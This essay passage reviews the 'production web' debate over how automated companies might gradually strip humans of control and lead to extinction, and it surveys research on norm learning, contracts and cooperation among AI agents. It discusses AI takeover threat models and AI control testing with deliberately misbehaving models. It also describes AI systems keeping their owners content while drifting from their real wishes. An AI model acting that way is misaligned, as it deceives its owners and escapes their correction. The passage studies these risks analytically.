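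He acknowledged that the scenario was not entirely new. He cited a passage in ARCHES that treats unemployment caused by automation as a slippery slope towards extinction. He also credited the blogger Scott Alexander with the term "ascended economy", used in 2016 for a network of companies that operates without humans. Later authors could therefore have met the idea without reading ARCHES.

### Would loyal machines let it happen?

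Christiano asked how shareholders could lose everything if their companies' AI systems were aligned with them. He argued that a company that served its owners well would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce efficiently, but would still hand over the proceeds when the owners wanted them. Its automated chief executive would warn the board about where events were heading. If food or oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity. He concluded that the AI systems in the story were not doing what their owners wanted, which was the problem alignment researchers were already trying to solve.

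Critch replied by describing how a board might knowingly give up control. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly so that its members can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act alone more often. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board would like all the others to stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may make reaching one harder.

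Christiano considered a system that keeps its owners content while drifting away from what they really want a standard example of misalignment, so part of the dispute was about what "alignment" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to treat "almost aligned" as "aligned". If each of a million actions has a 99.99 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is practically zero. In the November post, he had calculated that even a 55 per cent chance of a million safe actions requires each action to have about a 99.99994 per cent chance of being safe. The calculation is correct if failures are independent and a single one is enough to cause disaster. Most mistakes do not cause disaster on their own, because people can notice and correct them before they do irreversible damage.

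The two also disagreed about how much competition would disadvantage companies that look after people. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. In his example, participants in an economy save 99 per cent of their income on average, while one cautious owner saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to what each participant saves, the loss is smaller, at about 31 per cent.

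This assumes that everyone earns the same return on their savings. Critch was more concerned about an early period in which companies that consult people compete with companies that don't. For example, if two companies start at the same size and board meetings halve the growth rate of one, that company will have grown only 100-fold when its rival has grown 10,000-fold, and will be a hundredth of its rival's size. Providing for people could therefore cost little money even if waiting for their decisions would ruin a company. Christiano answered that a well-aligned system would stay loyal without constant supervision, so falling behind while waiting for people was itself a sign that alignment had failed.

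Critch also thought that the production-focused parts of rival societies might cooperate more easily than the societies themselves, because simple goals are easier to agree on than complicated human values. Christiano asked for an example, and argued that American widget makers who shared their best ideas freely with Chinese competitors would lose business and be eliminated by competition. Critch replied that two companies could still make a deal that benefited both. That is true, but it does not explain why companies would be better than governments at making such deals. The production web scenario needs that explanation because it has companies succeeding where governments fail.

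Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, argued that governments would step in, since the great powers already regulate companies and fight wars over much less than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were about to die along with everyone else, and only a handful of governments would need to agree to intervene. He accepted that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could prevent it.

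Critch replied that cultures devoted to efficiency could spread through small changes, none alarming enough to make leaders negotiate. Shulman's argument is stronger if the danger becomes unmistakable while governments can still act, and Critch's is stronger otherwise. Neither had evidence about future AI systems that could settle this. In 2021, Critch estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3 per cent chance that a single AI system or group would take over the world. He said both figures had fallen considerably over the previous three years or so, as computer scientists began to discuss such dangers and governments began to press for regulation.

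### Alignment or cooperation?

Even if Critch was right about the danger, technical research on cooperation might not be the best response. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested that people who had solved alignment for one person and one AI system could ask that system to design ways for AI systems to cooperate. In the November post, Critch had called leaving such questions to future AI systems "a terrible idea", because people would become less able to check whether the answers were reasonable. This objection is stronger for questions about what a society should value than for mathematical results about cooperation, which people may be able to check even if they could not have found them.

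Christiano also noticed a tension in Critch's position. Critch had dismissed some safety research, arguing that companies release a system once it is reliable enough, so better research only brings the release forward. In his production web scenario, however, companies accept less reliable systems in order to move faster. Critch explained that companies would set the required level of reliability to suit themselves, and that it could fall well short of what humanity needed. But he also admitted that cheaper and easier alignment would make companies less tempted to sacrifice reliability for speed, which is a reason to think alignment research would help even in his scenario.

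Shah, in a summary drafted for his newsletter, thought that the production web depended on failures of both alignment and coordination, and that removing either would make the story much less plausible. He guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought that each person's own interests mattered more than the difference. Critch agreed, but complained that almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody on cooperation. He predicted that this group would keep neglecting many-to-many delegation for at least another three to five years.

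Critch continued to develop the diagnosis. In 2023, he and Stuart Russell published a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI based on accountability. It classifies risks by whose actions lead to the harm, whether those people act together and whether they intend it. In an October 2024 post about why he works on AI in healthcare, Critch wrote of "industrial dehumanization" and linked back to the production web.

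## Related technical work under other names, 2020 to 2024

While Critch and his critics argued about whether AI systems that did what their owners wanted could still seriously harm them, other researchers were training small groups of AI agents to work together. They wrote about norms, contracts and cooperation, and mostly tested their ideas in simple computer games. Much of this work is relevant to social contract learning or human-compatible equilibria, although little of it came from ARCHES.

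*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an agenda published about half a year after ARCHES, uses "institution" as economists and political scientists do, to mean the beliefs, norms or rules that shape what members of a group can do and what results from their actions. Institutions matter most when each member would do better by leaving the work to others. One remedy is to have the same parties meet repeatedly, or to link their dealings to other dealings, as in trade negotiations. A norm such as tit-for-tat, in which each player copies the other's last move, can then sustain itself. A second remedy is to add outside rewards or penalties, and a third is to make conditional promises binding.

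The agenda covers several questions that ARCHES placed in its multi/multi category. Social contract learning concerns norms, and a program that cooperates only with cooperators is a kind of conditional promise. The agenda counts an institution as cooperative if it supports cooperation, mainly by solving coordination problems and aligning incentives. A network of automated companies that traded smoothly would qualify even if people no longer had any part in it. Like ARCHES, the agenda draws on older social science and does not require that humans keep a role.

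### Learning norms from punishment

An AI system has to learn unwritten norms before it can respect them. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn norms by watching who punishes whom. Every agent could see every punishment, but not the other agents' rewards or how they chose their actions. The DeepMind team had practical reasons for this restriction. Companies may have to keep their systems' rewards private, and people can't publish theirs, but human drivers and self-driving cars can both honk at bad driving. If cars recorded the honking in a shared database, a newcomer could use it to learn how customs differ between cities.

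Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that takes as input the scene just before one agent has a chance to punish another and estimates the probability, Ψ, that it will. If the agent does not punish, that counts as approval. Each agent also receives an extra reward that depends on whether its own punishments match the classifier's predictions for the group.

| What the agent does | Classifier's estimate | Extra reward |
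|---|---|---|
| Punishes | Ψ at least 0.5 | +α |
| Punishes | Ψ below 0.5 | −β |
| Does not punish | Any | 0 |

In the main experiments, the penalty for punishing behaviour that the group tolerates (β) was twice the reward for punishing an offender (α). An act becomes an offence only because the group has punished similar acts before, since the design does not specify which behaviour is wrong.

In one of the two test games, sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours. A colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so everyone benefits if all plant the same one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes freeloaders easy to spot. Agents punish each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards takes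 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. In the other game, agents must agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up.

Vinitsky and colleagues trained 20 groups on the berry game and 10 on the cleaning game. With the classifier, the leading colour made up more than half of the berries on average, and groups in both games earned more than groups of ordinary learning agents, even after subtracting the penalty for being hit. The number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from how the agents used punishment.

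But some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early in training and punished those who didn't, the classifier learned this pattern and the extra reward reinforced it. Social contract learning similarly risks preserving a society's faults.

The researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning, the group's earnings rose early and then declined. They suggested that the classifier might forget a rule once punishment succeeds, because agents stop breaking the rule and the classifier gets no more examples. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but then it can't learn new rules if the society changes them. Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as agents with access to the public record.

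A related 2022 study by Köster and colleagues used a classifier the researchers wrote by hand. Vinitsky and colleagues credit the study with showing that such a classifier can help agents learn to enforce and obey rules. They also cite it in discussing "silly rules", which do no direct good or harm.

Vinitsky and colleagues worked in parallel with ARCHES on a problem close to social contract learning, and they use the same example of competing companies' cars sharing a road. Their paper does not cite ARCHES and shares no author with it. They took their ideas from research on punishment in human societies and from earlier experiments with learning agents. Critch and Krueger had suggested cars as a test bed but no learning method, so there was little method to borrow.

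### Inferring the rules that others follow

Compliance can be evidence of a norm, as punishment can. If a hungry person walks past ripe apples, an observer may suspect that a rule forbids picking them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason this way.

They define a norm as a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has broken the norm. Some norms are prohibitions, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a deadline. When pollution in the river exceeds 30 per cent, for example, an agent in the role of cleaner has 20 steps to clean it. The learner starts with a list of 68 possible norms. It assumes that everyone else knows the same set of norms and follows it while pursuing their own interests.

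The learner updates its belief in each norm ν after seeing the other agents' actions a:

P(ν | a) ∝ π(a | ν) × P(ν)

This is Bayes' rule. P(ν) is the learner's earlier belief that the norm exists, and π(a | ν) is how likely the observed actions would be if it did. To estimate this likelihood, the learner works out what it would do in the other agents' position. It calculates the value Q of each action in the current situation s for an agent that obeys ν, and assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the better actions:

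π(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q<sub>ν</sub>(s, a))

An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the learner starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that picking a neighbour's apples is banned. A hungry agent would walk past the apples 80 per cent of the time if the ban existed and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. Each time the learner sees an agent walk past, the odds in favour of the ban quadruple. They start at 1 to 19 and reach 1,024 to 19 after five sightings, a probability of about 98 per cent. That is above the 95 per cent at which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan counted a norm as learned.

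In their main experiment, a learner joined three experienced agents who followed five norms, and it picked up most of the norms within 300 steps. Agents that learn by trial and error had needed millions of steps. The comparison favours the newer method because its learner had a list that included the correct norms, a reasonably accurate model of the world and a full view of the other agents' actions. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn from images of their surroundings.

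On average, the learner had acquired 83 per cent of the norms in use by the end, but only 32 per cent of the norms it inferred were actually in use. It mistook some regularities for rules. For example, the experienced agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move around when pollution was above 55 per cent, and concluded that moving was forbidden then. It also assessed each norm as if it were the only one, because weighing every combination of 68 norms was impractical, so it could accept several overlapping rules when one would have explained what it saw.

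The opposite error, missing a duty that does exist, may matter more for a social contract. One norm obliged a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant chasing the cleaner around the field. After 300 steps the learner's average belief in this duty was only 40 per cent, because it often treated the farmer's failures to pay as evidence that no duty existed. People also fail to meet obligations they still consider binding. An AI system that inferred duties only from behaviour would tend to discard those that are hardest to fulfil.

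Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also tested whether norms could outlast the agents who followed them. They simulated six agents with limited lifespans and replaced each agent that died with a newcomer that knew no norms. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when they lived for 600. A newcomer could learn the ban from all five other agents, because everyone obeyed it, but could learn its role's duties only from the one other agent in that role. Agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every ten steps and often abandoned a duty halfway through.

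The simulation included no people, but this result suggests a problem for AI systems that learn professional duties by watching people work. As companies automate a profession, fewer people remain to learn from, and the duties that only they performed may be the first to disappear.

In a last experiment, three agents with no established norms came to agree on some, many of which served no purpose. None of these experiments involved punishment, because the researchers had built the agents to want to comply with whatever norms they believed in. The researchers argued that designers can often build machines this way. This assumption is weaker when competing companies build the machines, since a company may profit from a system that is less inclined to follow norms than its rivals' systems are.

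### Norms in place of preferences

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's work is indirectly connected to ARCHES, although they do not cite it. They cite Zhi-Xuan's 2022 argument for *contractualist alignment*, in which AI systems follow norms that people have agreed on for each role the systems fill. For example, an energy grid might have to treat all citizens fairly, and a personal assistant might have to refuse to help its user harass someone.

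In making that case, Zhi-Xuan draws on Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis to argue that aligning each system with one person is not enough, and rejects the plan of solving the one-to-one problem first and the many-to-many problem later. This is the clearest influence of the 2020 text on an experiment in learning shared norms. The technical idea, however, came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who had compared instructions for an AI system to an incomplete contract, whose missing terms the parties fill in from the norms around them. The approach to learning norms therefore developed in parallel with Direction 27.

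The proposal distinguishes obeying the letter of a norm, obeying its implied terms as well, and understanding its purpose well enough to help people revise it. One critic replied that the first two would be awful. A machine that took norms literally would behave like a lawyer looking for loopholes. Even a careful reading might not help, because people wrote the rules for one another. Lobbying rules, for instance, may depend on a rough balance between how hard people can press their case and how well others can resist, which AI could upset.

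Zhi-Xuan answered that an AI system should keep several readings of a norm in mind, allow for missing terms and ask people when the readings conflict. Limits on seeking power could be among the implied terms of almost every role. Zhi-Xuan also thought the objection might apply strongly only once AI systems ran most of the economy, and hoped that good norms before then would let people control the transition. But the production web story describes such an economy, which companies reach through steps that seem acceptable at the time. The reply therefore depends on norms working well early enough to slow the change.

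Another critic asked whose agreement would count. Under majority rule, 60 per cent of people could approve norms that exploit the other 40 per cent, while a rule requiring unanimity might never produce any norms. Better inference methods can't settle this, because the question is which norms a machine ought to learn.

The agents in these studies started with only the knowledge of human customs that their designers gave them. Language models now start with more, because they are trained on human writing that covers honking, contracts and professional duties. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan already suggested using such models to supply a learner's initial beliefs about norms, to judge whether behaviour complies with them, or to translate legal documents into formal rules. Searching through a fixed list of 68 candidates looks dated by comparison, but it is still difficult to tell whether a pattern of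 behaviour is a rule or a habit, and whether a duty is absent or just unmet.

### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent can propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. If no other agent vetoes it, the contract binds them all for the rest of the game. Agents can still take any action, but the contract changes their rewards.

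One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which all the payoffs are zero or negative. Under the contract, any player who defects transfers 1.5 to the other player.

| Choices | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −1.5 each |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

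Without the contract, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with −2. The contract makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other does, so both get −1, and two selfish players have reason to sign it.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They assumed that all agents can see the full state of the game and that a single agent proposes the contract, choosing from a sufficiently wide range. Under these assumptions, every stable outcome that doesn't rely on empty threats gives the group the highest possible total reward.

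The theorem does not guarantee a fair division, and in its proof the proposer takes the entire gain. In the example, the proposer can also demand a transfer of 1 from the other player for signing. This leaves the proposer with 0 and the other player with −2, which is what that player would have had without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this can be unfair, and say that designers could limit the transfers, though this might reduce the total.

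This matters for human-compatible equilibria because a person's share depends on what happens if they refuse a contract. In the theorem, refusal returns everyone to the original game with the same players, but in a labour market, a company might respond by using a machine instead. As machines improve, refusing could leave a worker worse off, so worse contracts could become worth accepting, even while total output remained as high as possible.

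The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. One was a version of the cleaning game in which an agent could offer others a reward for each piece of rubbish they removed from the river. Standard training worked well in simple games but did poorly in the cleaning game with larger groups, probably because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, and then taught them which contracts to propose and accept.

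With this method, agents in the three more complex games almost always earned at least as much as a single controller trained to run all the agents. A perfect controller would never do worse than separate agents, but this one sometimes did because it had to learn to choose every agent's actions at once, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. The agents earned clearly less than the controller only in a two-agent harvesting game, where they had so much room that they rarely got in each other's way and needed no contract.

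Another of the games is close to the test bed that Critch and Krueger had suggested. Several cars approach a point where the road narrows, with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for each step of delay, while each car loses only 1. Under the contract, the ambulance pays cars according to how far behind it they are when it merges, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance. Real drivers are expected to let an ambulance through without a fee. The contract produces similar behaviour through payments, so it would be of little use to an ambulance that couldn't pay. Direction 27 aims instead for a car to recognise the duty to give way.

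Christoffersen and colleagues wrote the possible contracts for each game by hand, and their guarantee can fail if more than one agent is allowed to make proposals. Agents in these games cannot break a contract because it changes their rewards directly, whereas real companies need courts to enforce their contracts. The study does not cite ARCHES and takes its main ideas from the economics of contracts, so it too is work parallel to ARCHES. It resembles Rahwan's proposal for openly negotiated terms more than Critch and Krueger's idea of learning unwritten terms.

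### Institutions that read each other

The 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on programs that can read each other's source code is the closest continuation of research on human-compatible equilibria before 2025. Its theorems about self-fulfilling cooperation concern computer programs, but Critch and colleagues also wanted to apply them to human institutions, since a company can read another company's bylaws much as a program can read another program's code.

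Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions that each have a policy of cooperating once they know the other will. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, then attach their findings to a joint statement predicting that both will cooperate. Staff on each side read the statement, see from the findings that the other side is ready, and cooperate, which makes the prediction true. The paper calls this a "cooperative affidavit". Unlike a contract, it contains no penalties and only triggers policies that both institutions already have.

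Greater openness between institutions can also lead to conflict. Two institutions may cooperate only because neither knows enough to expect betrayal. If each is ready to defect as soon as it can confidently predict that the other will, openness can lead both to expect defection and therefore to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore advise that, before institutions reveal their inner workings, they adopt a policy of cooperating when they have evidence that the other will cooperate.

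The affidavit is easier to apply to people than the definition in ARCHES, which needed a program that predicts how a person behaves. An institution already has written procedures and records that outsiders can inspect, so nobody has to model a whole mind. But the argument for the affidavit is an analogy with the theorem, and Critch and colleagues left open whether there is a simpler proof closer to the affidavit's wording. Staff can also ignore written policies, whereas a program can't ignore its code.

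Even a reliable affidavit would protect cooperation between institutions but not the jobs of the people inside them. A company could replace its negotiators with software and still keep every promise in the affidavit. Its partners might even welcome the change, because software might make the company easier to inspect. ARCHES had listed this as one of the ways humans could lose their roles.

The paper also shows that a player with little capacity to check others can be exploited. One of its programs cooperates unless it can prove, within a fixed number of characters, that its opponent will defect. Against an opponent that always defects, a limit of ten characters is too short for any proof, so the program cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. A person dealing with a complex AI system is more like the program with the ten-character limit.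 Critch and colleagues also conjecture that their version of FairBot would exploit the program that cooperates by default, even when both have high limits.

Searching for proofs can take enormous computing time. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed that programs simulate each other instead, and argued that this needs less computation. Critch and colleagues replied that proof search can be very fast if a program tries the most useful proofs first, but they left demonstrating this on an ordinary computer as an open problem. By 2024, researchers had moved on to studying simulation among three or more programs, where they encountered the hydra-like growth described earlier.

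The 2022 paper shares its main mathematical tools and an author, Critch, with ARCHES. But those tools date from Critch's work in 2016, so he and new colleagues could have written much the same paper without ARCHES. The 2022 paper continues the part of Direction 29 about programs and leaves out the part about predicting a human, which was the new element in 2020.

### Playing well with people is not enough

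One could also approach human-compatible equilibria by training machines to be good partners for people. In a board game such as Diplomacy, where players need allies to win, a machine that makes brilliant but baffling moves may end up with none. A designer could therefore reward the machine for winning and penalise it for departing from the way people play. For a single decision, the machine would choose probabilities π for its possible actions so as to maximise

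Σ π(a) u(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

Here u(a) is the payoff from action a, and τ(a) is the probability that a model of human play gives to that action. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the machine's play is from the model's. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(u(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and an unusual one 10 per cent of the time, and the unusual move is worth one point more. The machine chooses the unusual move about 23 per cent of the time with λ = 1 and about 94 per cent with λ = 0.2. A very large λ makes it copy people almost exactly.

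Such a machine might be a pleasant and effective ally, but that would not give the human a secure role. Playing well with people means that the machine's side gets a good payoff when a human H plays against the machine Q. For H to be irreplaceable, whoever fills the human's seat must have nothing to gain from putting a program there. If U is the payoff to the human's side, this requires

U(H, Q) ≥ U(P, Q) for every available program P

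The penalty does not help make this inequality true. Even if Q earns its human partner a respectable 3 points per round, an employer who cares only about points will choose a program that would earn 3.1 in the same seat.

The method could even make it easier to replace people. An accurate τ could replace a person, like the model of the human in ARCHES's definition. So could a machine trained to stay close to human play, since it has learned to win while acting in ways people understand and trust. An employer who worried that customers would reject a strange machine would then have less reason to keep a person in the job.

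## Why the directions drew little technical work before 2025

Researchers produced a fair amount of work on norms, contracts and cooperation between 2020 and 2024, most of it not influenced by ARCHES. Whether that counts as "little" depends on what it is compared with and how closely a project must resemble the two directions to be included. Several people tried to count researchers or papers in those years. None set out to measure the influence of ARCHES, and every count leaves a lot out, but together they can show whether the directions did draw little technical work.

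### Counting researchers

The most detailed staffing estimates come from a yearly list of AI safety research programmes. Gavin, of Arb Research, and colleagues compiled the first edition, *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, in 2023. The second, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), gives ranges instead of single figures for most programmes.

| Research programme | Full-time staff, 2023 | Full-time staff, 2024 |
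|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk (conflict between AI systems) | 15 | 10–50 |
| FOCAL, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (game theory for AI systems) | 7 | 1–10 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems group (interactions between language models) | 4 | Inactive |
| Hierarchical agency (how smaller agents make up a larger one) | 4 | 1–10 |
| Boundaries (the separation between an agent and its surroundings) | 1 | 0.5 |
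| Pluralistic alignment and collective intelligence | No entry | 10–50 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 80? | 100+ |
| Training models to give better outputs | About 1,000 | 1,000+ |

In 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group was also responsible for the entry on hierarchical agency. Both entries name Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, so their headcounts overlap. If the group is counted only once, the total for it, the Center on Long-Term Risk and FOCAL is about 26 people, a third of Gavin's guess for reverse-engineering neural networks. The last row exaggerates the contrast because it consists largely of product teams at AI companies, which were unlikely to take up the ARCHES proposals in any case.

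Few of these people worked on anything close to the two directions. The 2024 review lists the standard alignment problems that each programme might help to solve. One of these problems is "Humans cannot be first-class parties to a superintelligent value handshake", which means, roughly, that very capable AI systems might strike a bargain over what to pursue together, and that people could not take part as equals. This is close to the worry behind human-compatible equilibria. The review matched the problem with none of the three programmes under the heading "Understand cooperation", but did match it with boundaries research and with hierarchical agency. The latter covers, for example, how to keep the human-friendly parts of a larger system from getting wiped out. These are outsiders' judgements, made after about an hour on each programme, but they suggest that even the small numbers in the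 table are too high.

In another respect the numbers are too low, because Gavin did not seek out academics who don't describe their research as alignment, and that excludes most of the work on learned norms and contracts. One reader named missing cooperation projects, such as Metagov, and a researcher reported that the list credited them with a grant they had never received. The 2024 edition covers only programmes that have something like a manifesto. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the compilers spent about two hours on each entry and processed a year of alignment preprints, so growth between editions may partly reflect a better search.

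### Counting papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted publications instead of people in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers |
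|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The count of zero papers on multi-agent safety overstates the neglect, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. They searched titles for certain words and, for papers not on the companies' own websites, counted only those whose first author worked at one of the three companies. This left out Melting Pot, a DeepMind suite of tests for cooperation among several agents, and the study by Vinitsky and others of agents that learn norms from punishment. DeepMind also had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, but it did not present its work as safety research. Adding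 a handful of papers would still leave the category far behind research on human feedback.

People who thought of themselves as working on AI safety did little on problems among many AI systems, and almost none of that work concerned unwritten social terms or a lasting role for humans. This is the gap to explain, and it is narrower than a general lack of research.

The people who surveyed the field knew about the 2020 proposals, so ignorance of them is unlikely to explain why the directions drew little technical work. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a 2022 overview of the field, lists Critch's post rating the research areas as one of its predecessors. Delaney and colleagues used ARCHES as one of seven main sources for their categories.

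### The easier case first

Critch and Krueger may have encouraged researchers to postpone work on many people and many AI systems by the way they ordered their report. They expected discoveries about one person and one AI system to help with two harder cases, one person with several systems and several people with one system, and discoveries about those to help with many people and many systems. Within each category, they expected research on comprehension to help with instruction, and research on both to help with control. They discussed each research direction at the earliest point in this order where it would be useful.

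ARCHES put only directions that had not already come up elsewhere in the many-to-many category, which partly explains why it has just four. Human-compatible equilibria, a control direction in that category, comes last, so a student who worked through the directions in order would have started with a different one. Progress on all the others should also make it easier.

Critch and Krueger said they were not ranking the directions, and they did not intend a timetable. They wrote that earlier research would "benefit but not subsume" later research. But they also described aligning one system with one person as the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society.

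If this reasoning held people back, we would expect them to have said so, and to have moved on to cases with more people or systems once methods for one person and one system worked well enough to sell. Some did say so, such as Vanessa Kosoy, who suggested that people could leave the design of cooperation to an aligned AI system. However, researchers had concentrated on the one-to-one case before ARCHES appeared, so the paper's arrangement of the cases could at most have reinforced an existing habit. Critch and Krueger thought researchers had started there because the one-to-one case is conceptually simpler, and because getting a system to do what even one person wants was still hard.

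The expected move to many-to-many problems did not happen either. Delaney and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made AI systems more useful to customers. Companies used it in chatbots sold to very large numbers of people. This resembles the situation ARCHES had warned about, in which a one-to-one success creates many-to-many problems as soon as it reaches the market. Yet safety researchers mostly turned to the next one-to-one problem, how to supervise a system whose work people can't judge. Gavin thought in 2023 that the big laboratories were "betting the farm" on solving it. Anyone who waits for the one-to-one case to be finished can delay indefinitely, because there is always another unfinished part.

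### Waiting for agents to study

Perhaps researchers had too little to observe. ARCHES discussed fleets of AI systems with different owners when self-driving cars were the nearest example and few people had encountered one. Language models that could act on a user's behalf came much later. The 2024 review dates the arrival of "agency" to October of that year.

On this account, research should grow once companies deploy agents. Delaney and colleagues were more cautious in 2024: they thought multi-agent safety would become more relevant to companies, because agents acting in the world would have to deal safely with one another, but they did not expect companies' incentives to shift strongly towards studying it. A shortage of agents also does not explain why some researchers stopped work they had already begun. In 2023, the Alignment of Complex Systems group, with four people and about $300,000,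 was already running experiments on how language models manipulate each other and resolve conflicts. One of its stated aims was to draw attention away from the field's focus on a single AI system. The 2024 review listed this work as inactive, without giving a reason.

Research on norms and contracts did not need deployed agents, since agents in simple computer games were enough. Research on human-compatible equilibria lacked a model that predicts how a person would respond to machines that don't exist yet, and having more agents on the market does not supply one. Social contract learning had more to gain from waiting for deployed agents, because an AI system can break people's unwritten expectations in ways worth studying only once it deals with people other than its owner.

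Researchers certainly spent time on language models, but it is harder to show that this work drew them away from these two directions in particular, because hardly anyone had started on them.

### Problems without an experiment

New researchers need a problem they can make progress on within months. Gavin described reverse-engineering neural networks as an excellent way into the field, with "lots of pre-chewed projects ready to go". This is one participant's view of why people joined another area. Nobody was offering similar projects for social contract learning, which had no agreed objective, dataset or measure of success.

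Researchers could have used the Melting Pot benchmark from 2021, but they would have had to add a new kind of score to show whether a human was easy to replace. Melting Pot measures tendencies such as cooperation, and agents can cooperate perfectly in a game with no role for a person.

Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on AI control either, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Outside the companies, Redwood Research had a definite procedure for studying it. Its staff would secretly replace a model with one built to misbehave, then see whether the safeguards caught it before a catastrophe occurred in a simulation. Gavin estimated that about ten people worked on this in 2023. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to follow if outsiders showed that the approach was promising. Control was as new to the companies as multi-agent safety, but it had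 a test that someone could pass or fail. It also had an organisation behind it, so its progress can't be credited to the test alone.

The examples that ARCHES did offer led to other kinds of work. The 2024 review describes a programme of the US National Science Foundation and the funder Open Philanthropy to apply established safety engineering to AI. The programme granted $18 million in 2024, including for projects on autonomous vehicles and multi-agent systems. Safety engineering of this kind can make a car much more reliable without addressing what its passenger owes to other road users.

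Researchers at FOCAL did some work on game theory for programs that can inspect each other, studying players who simulate one another. In response to a request for criticisms of each programme in the 2023 list, the laboratory wrote of its own, "our theory of change is not clearly relevant to superintelligent AI". If even specialists had this doubt, newcomers who worried mainly about very powerful AI had little reason to choose the subject.

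### Trust in ordinary institutions

Some influential researchers did not think the work was needed. In the argument over the production web, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman defended versions of the optimistic view that ordinary institutions would cope. Rohin Shah slightly favoured work on alignment.

Their later work fits what they said. In Gavin's 2023 list, Christiano is working on how to extract knowledge from a model, Shah belongs to a DeepMind alignment team of about 40, and Kosoy is developing a mathematical theory of what it means for an agent to be aligned with a person. Christiano had publicly given the reasons for his choice of research. Inability can't explain that choice, because he co-wrote the FairBot paper and knew the mathematics behind human-compatible equilibria as well as almost anyone.

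The cause is very well documented for these individuals. It is less certain how many others they persuaded, because people who never joined the debate left no record of their reasons.

The same view also implies that people worried about society as a whole should have gone into policy, and many did. According to the 2024 review, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had made AI governance research its top recommendation, after four years of recommending technical safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once known for its mathematics, had become a policy organisation. The staff estimates exclude governance, so they don't count any of this work. Some people who might have been expected to work on Direction 27 may have worked on policy instead.

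### Blame and money

Critch had argued in 2020 that companies would not pay for safety research on problems between companies. Delaney and colleagues gave more specific reasons. When harm comes from the interaction of several models, it may be less clear whom to blame than when a single model causes it. Each developer's reputation is then at less risk, and regulators find it harder to write effective rules. Rival developers might also have to test their systems together, which could mean revealing trade secrets or raising concerns under competition law.

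These are inferences about what companies stood to gain, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of the analysis. The inferences fit poorly with the fact that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on these questions, which shows that some senior people were interested. The incentives also differ between the two directions. A company may want its agents to respect local customs, because customers dislike being embarrassed, but it has much less reason to study how a customer could keep a human in the job that its product is meant to do.

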